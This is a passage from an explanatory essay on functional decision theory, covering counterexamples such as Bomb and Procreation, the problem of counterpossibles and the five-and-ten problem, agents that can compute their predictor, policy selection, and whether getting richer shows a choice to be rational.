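Schwarz thinks this is where the theory goes wrong. In his version, the agent can escape ruin with a single payment of $1 and is certain never to face such a threat again, so refusing sends no signal to anyone. FDT may still recommend refusing, because people who refuse rarely get threatened. "You are being blackmailed", Schwarz replies. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. One reader objected that an FDT agent would pay such a small sum to a fallible blackmailer. That is true if the blackmailer errs often enough, but if ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the agent would refuse to pay even $1 when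 the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million.

### Bomb

MacAskill's counterexample raises the stakes to the agent's life. The agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box they would take. If it predicted Right, it put a bomb in Left, and if it predicted Left, it put nothing there. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note telling the agent that it had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

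Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent should take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, the agent should take Left under FDT. If the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Suppose death is as bad as losing D dollars. The policy of taking Left then costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, and the policy of taking Right costs $100. Left costs less as long as D is below 10²⁶, which is a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

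MacAskill argues that this violates a principle any theory of choice should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of their state and of what each act will pay should take the act that pays most. He thinks a near-certain version would work just as well for readers who doubt that anyone should be completely certain of an empirical fact.

The principle alone can't support the objection. An agent who leaves $1,000 beside a visible million also violates it, as does a selfish hitchhiker who pays the driver, so anyone who approves of either choice has already given up the principle. In Bomb, by contrast, almost nobody would accept the loss, and the agent isn't compensated for it. An agent who leaves the $1,000 gets the million because of their policy. The policy of taking Left in Bomb saves $100 for agents who never see a bomb, but the one who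 does see it gets nothing in return.

Some defenders deny that FDT gives this advice, because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw two boxes with no bomb, the forecast depended only on the agent's response to that sight. An agent can then survive by having a policy of taking Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. This complaint about the wording is fair, but if a critic stipulates that the predictor forecast the agent's response to the bomb and the note, FDT recommends Left.

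*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) considers the repaired version and denies that the agent knowingly goes to their death. The simulated agent also sees a bomb, so an agent who sees one can't tell whether they are real or simulated. If they are simulated, taking Left means the box will be left empty and no one will die.

This borrows the argument that led Neal's causal agent to one-box, but the argument helps less here. Agents who expect to take Right should think there is a 50% chance that they are real, because the real agent will face a bomb too. Taking Left to save $100 would then carry a 50% chance of burning to death. Agents who are sure they will take Left can conclude that they are almost certainly the simulation, since a real agent with that policy hardly ever meets a bomb. Each expectation justifies the choice it predicts, and the argument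 gives agents no reason to start by expecting Left. A reader of the same essay asked what happens if the predictor analyses the agent's brain without simulating it. Agents would then have no reason to suspect that they are simulated, but FDT still seems to recommend Left.

Demski defends FDT without appealing to doubts about who one is. He says that FDT does best by the probabilities that define the problem, which give an agent who would take Left trillion-trillion-to-one odds of doing better than an agent who would take Right. He thinks that objecting that the agent can now see the bomb is like complaining about an excellent bet because it happened to lose. He also holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across that whole process, in which the scene with the bomb hardly ever occurs.

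Critics answer that the unlikely case has occurred. Unlike a gambler who has already lost, the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. People with this policy rarely end up facing the bomb, which is a good reason to adopt it beforehand. It is much less clear why that should persuade someone who is already facing the bomb, has no future dealings to protect and will die by following the policy.

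*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to keep the theory's recommendations but bases them on something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than on decision theory. Before the predictor ran its simulation, the agent would have wanted to be a person who takes Left, and taking Left honours that wish. This motive is easier to understand, but one can still ask why anyone should die for a wish they may never have formed.

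### Procreation

The defence that such scenes are rare doesn't cover every counterexample. In one of Schwarz's cases, an agent is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make the agent's own life miserable. The agent values existing very highly, even in misery, and has reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

If FDT recommended against having children, the father would probably have had none, and the agent would probably not exist. So an agent following FDT has a child and is miserable. Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life 60 and a contented childless life 100, and there is a 50% chance the agent would never have existed if the function had returned "no children". FDT scores having a child at 60 and not having one at 0.5 × 100 = 50. Causal decision theory scores having a child at 60 and not having one at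 100, because the agent already exists and nothing they do now will change that.

The agent's own existence corresponds to the full box. The agent can observe it, but under FDT can't take it as given when comparing the options. But this case involves no freak error. If fathers who follow FDT have children for this reason, those children will face the same choice and be miserable in turn. Schwarz says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such cases.

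Some of Schwarz's readers replied that the case is impossible. They argued that the father's existence didn't depend on his own choice, so he had no reason to accept a miserable life unless he was reasoning about his own father in the same way, and so on back through the generations. Somebody must have started the line for a different reason. Schwarz answered that he had never assumed the father faced the same choice. The agent only needs some reason to believe he did, and both older theories can handle that belief without paradox.

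Others called the comparison unfair because the two agents aren't choosing between the same outcomes. A causal agent who remains childless has a good life, while an agent following FDT who does the same would probably never have lived. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange with a defender of FDT who writes as Heighn, replies that the decision is whether to have a child. Agents who take the causal theorist's advice end up contented, while those who take Heighn's end up miserable. The person making the decision is alive whichever way they choose, whereas the charge of unfairness assumes that a childless agent following FDT would probably never have been born.

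## When a prediction counts as running the same decision function

So far, FDT's critics have accepted that it gives definite recommendations and objected to some of them. But in each example, somebody first drew a diagram in which the forecast depends on F, the output of the agent's decision function. FDT has no general rule for drawing such a diagram. A rule would have to specify what would follow if F were different and which things in the world compute F.

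### Supposing the impossible

A deterministic function returns only one output for a given input. If A() returns 1, then "A() returns 2" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". Asking what would happen if A() returned 2 is a counterpossible, a "what if" question that assumes something logically impossible. FDT needs an answer to such a question for every option the agent turns down.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that mathematicians rely on this in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive an absurdity and reject the supposition. If FDT's suppositions work in the same way, he says, the theory is "doomed". It would then follow that if F were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars, and every other claim would be true too.

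Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory has a similar difficulty. In a deterministic world, an agent's body can do only one thing, yet a causal agent still imagines it doing others. Schwarz denies that the cases are alike. He argues that when a causal agent who will take both boxes imagines taking one, they imagine a world in which their decision function returned "one box", and that world contains no contradiction. In his view, only an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false.

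### An agent that proves the wrong thing

*Embedded Agency* discusses the five-and-ten problem, which shows how this can mislead an agent that makes no logical errors. The agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own code and searches for a proof, up to some very large length, that the $5 note pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

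1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes the $5.
2. In that case the first half of S is true. So is the second half, because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's axioms are enough to establish this from its code.
4. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
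5. S therefore has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has proved that if it takes the $10 note, it gets nothing. This is vacuously true because the agent never takes that note, but it is terrible advice for choosing between the notes. The agent described earlier, which searches for proofs about world(), can make the same mistake.

One repair is to make the agent first look for a proof that it will *not* take some option, and take that option at once if it finds one. A consistent agent can never find such a proof, because it would then take the option and make the proof's conclusion false. Toy models based on the logic of provability build on this idea and treat an option as possible if the agent's axioms don't rule it out, so even a deterministic agent has several possible options to compare. These models describe agents that search for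 proofs in very simple worlds, and are still far from describing an agent with ordinary, uncertain beliefs about a predictor.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares leave open

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They first write the theory with an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and adjusts all the agent's probabilities to fit a world where that sentence holds. They don't know how to define this operator, which could give, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false.

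Yudkowsky and Soares therefore require the agent to have a graph showing how a change in any mathematical fact would change everything else, which lets them use Pearl's method unchanged. In the examples, they draw the graph themselves. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the arrows that lead out of F. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that a solution exists within Pearl's framework.

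They nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to reason about only a narrow range of counterpossibles, those about how other people's forecasts would vary with its own output, and humans seem to do this fairly well.

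Unlike the mathematicians, an agent following FDT has to keep comparing both outputs even when it is almost certain that it will take one box. The mathematicians can entertain both answers because they don't know which is right, and they would stop if somebody settled the conjecture.

Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossible supposition that FDT gives a different output. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is an ordinary supposition because such agents are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which agents imagine having a different decision function. They objected that the predictor forecasts the function the agent actually has, so the agent still has to imagine a forecast of *that* function coming out differently.

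Their objection works if the agent imagines swapping functions only at the moment of choice. It is less convincing if the agent imagines the swap happening before the examination, since the predictor would then have examined a different sort of agent and forecast accordingly. Sjölander's Δ measures the effect of such a change. But this approach covers only forecasts that can be traced back to the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to cover two species that arrive at the same decision theory independently, and changing one in the past would not affect the other.

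### Attempts to supply the missing rule

On the standard philosophical account of "what if" statements, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, a statement is true if its claim holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true. If there are no such worlds, the statement is trivially true, so the account gives no way to distinguish good counterpossibles (statements with impossible suppositions) from bad ones. Some philosophers add impossible worlds, in which a mathematical falsehood holds but most other things stay as they are. This allows the answers FDT requires, but the agent still needs to know which impossible world is most like the actual one, and the original question of whether the forecast changes in that world remains open.

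Schwarz shows how much depends on such details. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. If it recommended both boxes instead, it might no longer recommend smoking. Unless the agent can hold the smoking recommendation fixed, it may choose boxes partly to influence that recommendation. Schwarz also doubts that the adjusted probabilities would still be probabilities. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. An agent certain of some axioms but not of what follows from them violates the ordinary rules of probability, and Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to use, assumes that those rules hold.

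In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek lists the need for a theory of counterpossibles among the main challenges to FDT, along with FDT's counterintuitive recommendations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had appeared in a philosophy journal without such a theory, since simple examples don't require one.

Researchers on logical uncertainty have tried another approach, studying how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns these probabilities by running a kind of market in mathematical sentences. The price of a sentence is its probability, and prices move until no trader with limited computing power can keep making money from them. While an agent that uses a logical inductor is still unsure of its own output, it can give both options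 a positive probability and condition on each, so it doesn't need to suppose anything impossible.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, argues that an agent of this kind eventually gets the five-and-ten problem right if it sometimes explores by trying another option at unpredictable moments. Because it occasionally takes the $10 note, it can't go on believing that the note is worthless.

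Exploration also causes a problem in a case called Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses while exploring. An agent that starts out wary crosses only when it explores, so it sees the bridge explode each time and becomes warier. Demski thinks that even an agent with sensible initial beliefs will end up refusing to cross, because it will eventually find an argument, again using Löb's theorem, that crossing leads to an explosion. Demski had not checked this proof in detail.

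By October 2026, nobody had produced a generally accepted method for drawing FDT's graph. The lack of one matters more the less the predictor resembles the agent. It matters little when two copies of a program face each other, because almost everyone agrees on how their outputs vary together.

### From an exact copy to a passport

Predictors can use anything from a perfect copy of the agent to a single fact about them. The last column assumes the standard prizes:

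| What the predictor uses | Would the forecast change if F did? | FDT's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the agent's program | Always | One box |
| A program written differently that always gives the same answers | Always | One box |
| A rough model that matches F 60% of the time, whichever output F has | Sometimes | One box |
| The agent's nationality | Apparently not | Both boxes |

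Even the criterion in the second row cannot always be checked, because no general method can determine whether any two given programs always give the same answers. An agent may therefore share a function with its predictor and be unable to find this out, even by reading both programs carefully.

In the third row, the probability that the box is full is 0.6 if F is "one box" and 0.4 if F is "both boxes". The difference is far above the 0.001 required for FDT to recommend one box.

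The last row leads to an objection in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which argues that FDT does not one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was among the main reasons for proposing it. FDT treats a forecast based on a passport like one based on eye colour, and recommends taking both boxes however accurate the forecast is.

Whether this counts against FDT depends on why someone favors taking one box. Those persuaded by the predictor's record alone will think FDT gives the wrong answer, while those who agree with Neal that the agent should take both boxes when the predictor sorts people into categories will think it gives the right one.

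FDT can still recommend one box when the story doesn't reveal the predictor's method. Let g be the agent's probability that the forecast comes from an accurate model of their reasoning, and suppose that otherwise it comes from their passport. If there is a model, one-boxing is better by $999,000. If there isn't, it is worse by $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

999,000g − 1,000(1 − g) = 1,000,000g − 1,000

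which is positive when g is above one in a thousand. An agent who has heard only that the predictor is very good will probably give that much credence to some kind of model. FDT recommends both boxes only to agents who are nearly certain that the predictor has none.

### Whether the verdict jumps

MacAskill also objects that under FDT, the rational choice can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. A predictor could be altered in small steps, from a clerk who reads passports to a machine that reproduces the agent's thoughts. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes at the start of this series and one box at the end. Somewhere in between, a tiny change to the predictor must reverse the rational choice, which seems arbitrary.

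The formula above suggests an answer. As g rises, the gain from one-boxing rises with it:

| g | Expected gain from taking one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 |

The advice switches from taking two boxes to taking one at 0.001, but the options are worth the same there, so the choice matters little. Any theory that compares expected utilities switches at some point. Evidential decision theory switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005.

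Causal decision theory also has a switch of this kind. Suppose a random device determines whether the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, using a perfect forecast, or afterwards, having watched the choice. The contents match the choice either way, so the results look the same to an observer. Yet a causal agent takes one box if the chance of the box being filled afterwards is above one in a thousand, and otherwise takes both. If small changes in hidden causes can alter what a causal agent should do, it is hard to see why small changes in hidden computations should not also be able to alter what an agent should do.

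This reply deals with the jump if dependence comes in degrees. In the formula, it does so only because g measures the agent's uncertainty about which of two clear cases they are in. An agent who knows exactly how a halfway machine works has no such uncertainty, but still needs to know how much its forecast depends on F when it reproduces some of their reasoning and replaces the rest with a rule of thumb. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of FDT will require a theory of "algorithmic similarity" as well as one of logical counterfactuals. Until someone provides that theory of similarity, the reply shows only that FDT could avoid an arbitrary jump.

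### Who else computes the agent's function

The formal definition of FDT makes it hard to say who shares a function with whom, because the function takes the agent's entire set of beliefs as input. On a strict reading, a model that leaves out what the agent had for breakfast is working with a different input, so F doesn't determine the model's output. Almost no predictor except an exact copy would then count. On a loose reading, F is FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, whichever agent faces it. Schwarz reads it this way when he says that if FDT recommended two boxes, "any FDT agent throughout history would two-box". Yudkowsky and Soares need a reading in between, where breakfast doesn't matter but the arguments about the boxes do.

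A predictor doesn't count as running an agent's decision function, F, just because its forecast matches F's output. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box for everyone, without examining anyone. Its forecast matches every one-boxer's choice, but an agent should still take both boxes, because the predictor would have filled the opaque box even if F's output had been "both boxes". To distinguish this predictor from a simulation, we have to ask what would have happened if F's output had been different. So we can't work out which systems compute F first and deal with these counterpossibles afterwards.

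This also complicates the case of the passport. To predict from nationality, the predictor needs to know how people of that nationality choose, and Neal's predictor finds out by putting a sample of them in front of the boxes. Some of them may reason exactly as the agent does. Take 1,000 Norwegians, of whom 350 would take one box whatever the arguments and 250 would take both. The other 400 think like the agent. The predictor then expects every Norwegian to do what most of the sample did:

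- If F is "one box", 750 of the sample take one box, and the predictor fills the agent's box.
- If F is "both boxes", 650 of the sample take both, and the predictor leaves it empty.

The forecast depends entirely on F, although the predictor has never examined the agent, so FDT recommends taking one box. If instead only 100 of the sample think like the agent, 300 always take one box and 600 always take both, then most of the sample will take both boxes whatever F is. The forecast no longer depends on F, so the agent should take both boxes.

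FDT's criterion therefore differs slightly from Neal's distinction between sorting and simulating. A predictor that only sorts people can still make a forecast that depends on the agent's function, if enough of the people in its records were computing that function. But a stranger's reasoning must match the agent's very closely to count as another run of it. Two people may take one box for different reasons, and a new argument might then persuade only one of them.

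### Whether there is a fact about what a system computes

MacAskill's most fundamental objection is that nothing about a physical system settles which algorithm it is running. If he is right, there is no fact about whether the predictor is running the agent's function, and so no fact about what FDT recommends.

Suppose the predictor's computer finishes by lighting a green lamp or a red one. If green means "one box" and red means "both boxes", the computer has reproduced the agent's reasoning. If the meanings are swapped, it has computed a different function, which always gives the opposite answer. Nothing inside the machine determines which meaning is correct.

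This ambiguity is harmless in Newcomb's problem. A machine that always gives the opposite of F's answer depends on F just as much as one that always gives the same answer. The agent cares about which lamp would light for each output and whether the predictor fills the box on green or on red. Both are facts about the machinery that hold whatever we take the colours to mean.

Stranger interpretations cause more trouble. With enough freedom in how to interpret a physical process, someone could pair each stage of a thunderstorm with a step in the agent's deliberation and claim that the storm computes F. FDT would then have the agent consider how the weather would have differed if F had output "both boxes", and large enough differences could outweigh the million.

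A defender of FDT can require that an interpretation also fit what the system would have done with other inputs. A working calculator meets this requirement because it would have displayed the right sum for other numbers. The storm doesn't, because somebody drew up the pairing after watching it, and the pairing can't be used to predict anything about another storm. The requirement excludes the most absurd cases, but several sensible interpretations of the same machine may remain, at different levels of detail, and whether the machine shares the agent's function may depend on which one we use.

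Yudkowsky and Soares might not think a deeper fact is needed. They take no position on what a computation is, and they compare the hypothetical worlds an agent considers to notes on scratch paper, which only have to be useful. This makes FDT easier to accept but weaker as a standard. If two agents face the same predictor and draw different graphs, we need a way to tell which one is mistaken. In causal decision theory an experiment can often settle this, but FDT has no equivalent test yet.

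### The agent that can compute the forecast

So far the predictor has known at least as much about the agent as the agent knew about the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev described the reverse case in 2011, under the name "agent simulates predictor". The predictor runs a fairly short calculation, and the agent has enough computing power to repeat that calculation before choosing. One would expect the extra power to help, but it can cost the agent almost a million dollars:

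1. The agent runs the predictor's calculation and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. Full or empty, taking both boxes now pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever the calculation showed.
4. The predictor is too slow to simulate all of this, but it doesn't have to. It can reason in general terms that the agent will take both boxes whatever it finds.
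5. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to calculate what the boxes contain might have taken one box and received the million. The stronger agent is like someone facing transparent boxes, except that it learned the contents by reasoning.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns this into a precise model using two standard sets of mathematical axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) covers the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual foundation for set theory, is stronger and proves that everything provable in PA is true. The agent looks for a proof that some option yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first option for which it finds a proof. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

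When the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more time, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The predictor can follow the agent's entire run using PA. The agent can't follow the predictor's entire run, but it can prove in ZFC that the predictor will be right. It concludes that taking one box yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better and takes one box. The predictor has foreseen this choice and filled the box.

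The result changes if the agent instead has more time and the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can then trace the predictor's run to the end. It first looks for a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and it soon finds one if the box is full. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both boxes in either case. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

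A commenter on the model suggests that the agent might be right to take both boxes, because an agent limited to PA doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter also worries that the agent can prove that taking one box would yield $0 but not that it would yield $1,000,000. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent reasons soundly to an unhelpful conclusion about the option it doesn't take.

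The disadvantage also appears in games between two players. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* repeats a game of Slepnev's, which Soares and Fallenstein also describe. A human and an agent who can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever they write and choose the best response, so the human writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9 and does best by writing 1, so the human gets more because they cannot simulate the agent.

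Causal and evidential theorists need not find this puzzling, because they already hold that an agent who knows what is in the box should take both, however it found out. The case is awkward for FDT, which is supposed to take one box when the predictor is reliable. FDT still takes one box if someone supplies a graph with an arrow from F to the forecast. But an agent that has to work out the graph itself has just calculated that the box is empty. It would have to imagine that this calculation came out differently, and nothing in the theory explains when it should do that.

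### Choosing a policy before thinking too long

FDT handles transparent boxes by having the agent choose a policy for whatever it might see. Demski extends this idea to conclusions the agent might reach. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its early, uncertain probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and responds to the results as the policy prescribes.

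The agent chooses its policy before it knows what the predictor will forecast. Its early probabilities still connect "my policy is to take one box" with "the box is full", so it adopts that policy. The predictor doesn't have time to follow all the agent's later thinking, but it can follow the short calculation that selects the policy, so it fills the box. The agent may later compute the forecast and find that the money is there, but by then it has a policy of taking one box even in that case.

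The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take one box with a probability just above 95% and both boxes otherwise, averaging a little under $1,000,050. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to that chance, the agent does best by always taking one box. An agent using the same method doesn't pay in XOR blackmail because, according to the early probabilities, paying doesn't make the disaster less likely.

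Demski still calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because the outcome depends on when the agent chooses its policy. An agent that chooses too early may settle on a foolish policy because its beliefs are still close to guesswork, while one that chooses too late already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. Demski's results show what happens in the long run under a suitable schedule, but give no principle for picking one.

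In another of Demski's examples, a designer builds an agent to plant flowers, reads its code and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never have existed. It adopts a policy of planting if it chooses before working out that it exists, but not if it chooses afterwards. If the designer has given it axioms about itself or a camera to look through, it may know from the start that it exists, and then policy selection can't help. The father in Schwarz's case about having children also raises the question of whether an agent should reason as if its own existence were still open. One reader of Demski's post warned that an agent that ignores too little of what it knows may miss chances to cooperate, while one that ignores too much may hand control to beings that don't exist.

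Demski also draws a conclusion about counterpossibles in general. Someone outside a decision problem can replace one agent with another and see how the result changes, so it makes sense to ask what each choice would have led to. The agent inside can't do this, because for it "things are just the way they are". The nearest it can come is to reason from an earlier stage of its own thinking, when it didn't yet know the answer. Different stages give different answers about what would follow from another choice. Some of them have most of the properties we would want, but Demski doesn't think any one of them is correct.

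## Whether getting richer shows a choice to be rational

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's foundations are incomplete, but they rest much of their case on results. In Newcomb's problem and several others, agents who follow FDT end up with more money than those who follow causal decision theory. One-boxers made the same kind of argument in the 1970s, when they taunted two-boxers with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

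### The argument and the standard replies

Ahmed and Price's 2012 argument from average returns has roughly these steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers make more money on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So causal decision theory recommends the foreseeably worse option to anyone who faces the problem.

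One-boxers conclude that one-boxing is rational. Two-boxers accept the first two steps of the argument but object to the third, which moves from comparing two groups of people to comparing two options open to one person.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Joyce argued in 1999 that an agent who follows causal decision theory, unlike the one-boxer, makes the best of a situation the predictor has already fixed.

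*Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so with the usual prizes Erica would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe protests that the comparison is unfair: "you had more money in front of you!" She eventually concludes that a rational agent is one who creates wealth in the long run, not one who has it.

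She also reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes, where evidential agents usually get only $1,000. Anyone who defends evidential decision theory on the grounds that its followers get richer has to explain why their doing worse in the transparent game doesn't count against it. FDT doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the $1,000 in both games.

Lewis didn't think his reply could force a one-boxer to give in. He had hoped that both sides could accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, whatever rationality turned out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by the *evidential* standard. There are three possibilities:

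- If one-boxing is irrational by that standard, the million goes to one-boxers. But then one-boxing is excellent news, which makes it rational.
- If two-boxing is irrational, the million goes to two-boxers, and two-boxing becomes rational for the same reason.
- If neither is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, so one-boxing is irrational after all.

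Each possibility leads to a contradiction, so the predictor can't do what he announced. On the evidential theory, announcing a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational, so irrational people could get rich only from a reward they didn't expect. One-boxers can therefore deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and two-boxers can maintain that it does, without either side being inconsistent. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from riches doesn't settle the debate over causal decision theory.

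### Paying to be bound

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a causal agent who has not yet been examined would pay up to $979,000 for a binding commitment to take one box. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the same agent would pay up to $1,000 to be released from it. If the agent knew beforehand that someone would sell them a release, the predictor could know it too, and the commitment would be worthless.

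Causal theorists think it is rational to commit to taking one box before the predictor makes its forecast, and to take both boxes afterwards. They consider this consistent because they apply the same formula each time, and the agent can influence the forecast only before it is made. Similarly, a student has reason to revise before an exam but not after it, when revising can no longer affect the grade.

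But before the exam, the student has no reason to bind themselves to revising afterwards. The causal agent does want to bind their later self, who will disagree about the same act. Some causal theorists, such as Burgess and Joyce, accept this conflict. The conflict is a fault if a good theory should let people rely on their own later choices without paying to restrict them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, an agent following FDT never wants to switch theories in a fair problem, even after receiving a blackmailer's letter.

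Schwarz suggests getting some of these benefits by changing what the agent cares about. A proud enough agent would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay, so blackmailers leave them alone. An agent who minds a twin's prison sentence as much as their own will stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. Both can follow causal decision theory. To make an agent successful in a world like ours, Schwarz would design it to follow causal decision theory and care what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never arises. His suggestion may explain why people keep bargains and resist threats, but it doesn't help an agent who cares only about money.

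### What makes a problem fair

It is easy to invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Agents who follow it do badly in most problems, but they do very well if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. Their success in that problem is not a good reason to adopt the rule. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's predictor is similarly biased in favour of evidential decision theory and FDT.

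Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in the alphabet case responds to how people decide, while Newcomb's responds only to what it expects them to choose. Someone who predictably takes one box because they dislike transparent boxes also gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the alphabetical rule's results elsewhere already show that it is bad. A two-boxer who says that the predictor rewards irrationality is assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

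Some defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

A forum post, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, proposes an "Inverse Newcomb's Problem" in which it seems to lose. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects that the agent would take both boxes in the *standard* problem. In the inverse problem itself, everyone should take both. If the forecasts are correct, the payoffs are:

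| | Standard problem | Inverse problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| FDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The causal agent finishes $1,000 ahead. Readers of the post objected that the inverse problem rewards people for what they would choose in a different situation, which makes it unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. One reader invented a third problem that pays people who would take one box in the standard problem, which reverses the ranking.

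Another reader pointed out that the totals depend on what the FDT agent knows. If it knew it would face both problems, it would compare $1,001,000 for one-boxing in the standard problem with $1,002,000 for two-boxing, and take both boxes each time. It would then earn the same amount as the causal agent.

Other rigged problems are harder to exclude. Suppose someone owns a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem seems to meet the definition. Yet the FDT agent always loses, while causal and evidential agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of a causal agent. They say they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, or whether one always exists.

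Schwarz doubts that "depends" has a neutral meaning here. If it means evidential dependence, he says, evidential decision theory will often do better than FDT. Causal theorists will say that even the standard Newcomb problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. If he is right, FDT's success in fair problems can persuade only people who already accept its idea of dependence.

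### Comparing choices and comparing agents

Schwarz also objects to judging a choice by how well the type of agent who makes it tends to do. If a follower of causal decision theory and a follower of functional decision theory have both received a blackmailer's demand, or can both see a million dollars in a transparent box, the follower of causal decision theory ends up better off. Functional decision theory does better only if we also count how often each type of agent gets into each situation.

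He agrees that it can make sense to consider which situations an agent will face. An engineer who wants to build the agent that will gain the most utility over its lifetime should do so. But which agent the engineer should build depends on the environment. If somebody plans to give FDT agents terrible options and causal agents excellent ones, the engineer shouldn't build an FDT agent, even though this wouldn't show that FDT gives bad advice.

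One of Schwarz's readers replied that the situations in which causal agents do better are rare when predictors are reliable, so FDT agents still do better overall. Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often have the higher average across a population. He proposed judging a theory instead by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". By that test, selfish causal agents generally win. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

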